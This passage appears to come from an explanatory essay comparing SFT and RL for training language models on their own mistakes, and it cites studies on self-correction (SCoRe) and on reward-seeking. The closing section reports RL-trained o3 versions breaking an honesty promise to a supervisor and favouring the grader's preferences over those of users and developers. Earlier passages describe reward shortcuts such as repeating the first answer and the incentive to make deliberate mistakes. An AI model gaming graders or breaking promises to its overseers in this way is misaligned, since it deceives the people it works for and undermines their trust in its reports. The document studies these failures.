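Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, applied the same idea to language models. They start with an expert's solution and repeatedly propose a rewritten version that keeps the expert's information and reaches a correct answer. If a rewrite and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, they always accept a version that is more probable under the model, and they accept one that is half as probable half the time. In theory, enough repetitions would produce the kind of solutions you would get by sampling from the model and keeping only the correct ones, but in practice the procedure is approximate. On chemistry problems,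 SFT on the rewritten solutions led to more learning and less forgetting than SFT on the originals. It also did better than an on-policy method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen expert data.

These results show that familiar text is easier to learn from, but they are weaker evidence about accumulated errors. All the rewritten solutions reach a correct answer, so they offer little practice at recovering from mistakes. Forgetting also differs from error accumulation, because a model that has forgotten some chemistry may get the first token of an answer wrong, before the prefix contains any of its own mistakes.

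SFT doesn't always cause much forgetting. Nie trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics. Mild SFT raised its score from 44.8% to 51.2%, and light RL raised it to 47.2%. Both caused almost no loss on two tests of other abilities. Much more aggressive SFT lowered the mathematics score to 42.0% and harmed the other abilities. These were small runs of one model, but they show that the strength of training can matter as much as the source of the training text.

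Nie also used the damaged model as a teacher for on-policy distillation, and the student outperformed its teacher on all three tests. Nie takes this as evidence that the student's own states are important. But before any training, the model had already outperformed the damaged teacher on all three, so a student that started from there could have stayed ahead by changing very little.

### Learning to correct one's own mistakes

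In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues studied the case closest to the original worry. They asked a model to solve a problem, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to try again, without saying whether the first attempt was right. The first attempt was therefore a prefix that the model had written itself and might have to correct.

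They compared two kinds of SFT with SCoRe, their own RL method, on competition mathematics problems. One kind used examples in which the original model had successfully corrected itself. The other paired its wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The last two columns give shares of all problems:

| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
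|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong and right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

To find out why SFT did so little, the researchers had the model trained on pairs correct both its own first attempts and those of the base model, which had written the mistakes in the training data. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the base model's attempts, including attempts at new problems, but substantially worse at correcting its own. Kumar told VentureBeat in *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge* that such a model may learn to fix the base model's mistakes without being able to detect its own.

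The difference was large even though the two sets of prefixes came from closely related models, which is strong evidence of a harmful mismatch. Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they trained models on planted errors. However, training also changes which problems the model gets wrong, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to fix regardless of which model made them.

The programming results support the same conclusion. SFT on pairs raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as much as SCoRe did (60.6%). But when the same model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, while SCoRe's rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. Who made the mistakes wasn't the only difference between the two tasks. The other model's programs were all known to be wrong, whereas the model revising its own work had to decide whether to change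 anything, and the repair problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

RL automatically trains a model on its own mistakes, which should remove the mismatch, but this doesn't always teach the model to correct them. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary RL and rewarded the second of two attempts, both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes. So RL on a model's own output is probably not the whole reason thinking protected Qwen3 models from their earlier errors in the running-sum test.

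SCoRe discourages this shortcut in two stages:

1. Reward the second attempt, with a strong penalty if the first attempts drift away from the original model's. The model can then earn more only by getting better at revising.
2. Reward both attempts, with a bonus for improvement between them: α × (second reward − first reward), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

With α = 2, a model receives a total reward of 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for being right both times, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. It could therefore get a higher reward by making a deliberate mistake and correcting it than by being right from the start. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this, since first attempts also improved, and a penalty for moving away from the original model may have helped to prevent it. The gain from the second attempt was 4.4 points with the full method,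 but only 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. When Kumar and colleagues replaced RL in the second stage with SFT on successful corrections, the gain was again 2.2 points, and both attempts were less accurate.

Before SCoRe training, revising lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics by 11.2 points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this headline 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The model still left about 85% of its wrong first attempts uncorrected. In programming, most of the improvement came from fixing more mistakes. The share of all problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%.

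### What RL leaves and what it adds

RL gives a model practice only on the text it writes itself. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in one answer out of 50 and recovers from it one time in 100. It will write a successful recovery only once in 5,000 answers. As training makes the mistake rarer, the model also gets less practice recovering from it. A change of subject or a new software tool can later lead the model into mistakes it rarely or never made in training.

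Very hard problems cause a similar difficulty. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of containing a correct one. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group that has no correct answers. Karan and colleagues give this as a reason to use expert solutions, which can show a model something it would never have found by itself.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same credit, as self-critical training does. If a model makes a mistake, repairs it and reaches the right answer, training makes both the mistake and the repair more likely. Telling their effects apart can take very many samples. Suppose one choice early in a long task raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 51%. It would take about 20,000 runs with that choice, and as many without it, for the difference in success rates to be twice its standard error. SFT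 gives the model a target at every token, although those targets follow prefixes the model didn't write.

RL can also create a new mismatch between training and use. A grader scores every answer during training, but in use there may be no grader, or the user may want something the grader didn't reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether RL had taught models to aim for whatever the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do.

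The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, or the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
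|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences about programming style more often than those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less during training. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and Højmark and colleagues studied intermediate versions without safety training, so the figures may not hold for released models. But the effect doesn't depend on mistakes in the prefix, and training on more of the model's own output wouldn't remove it if the grader stayed the same.
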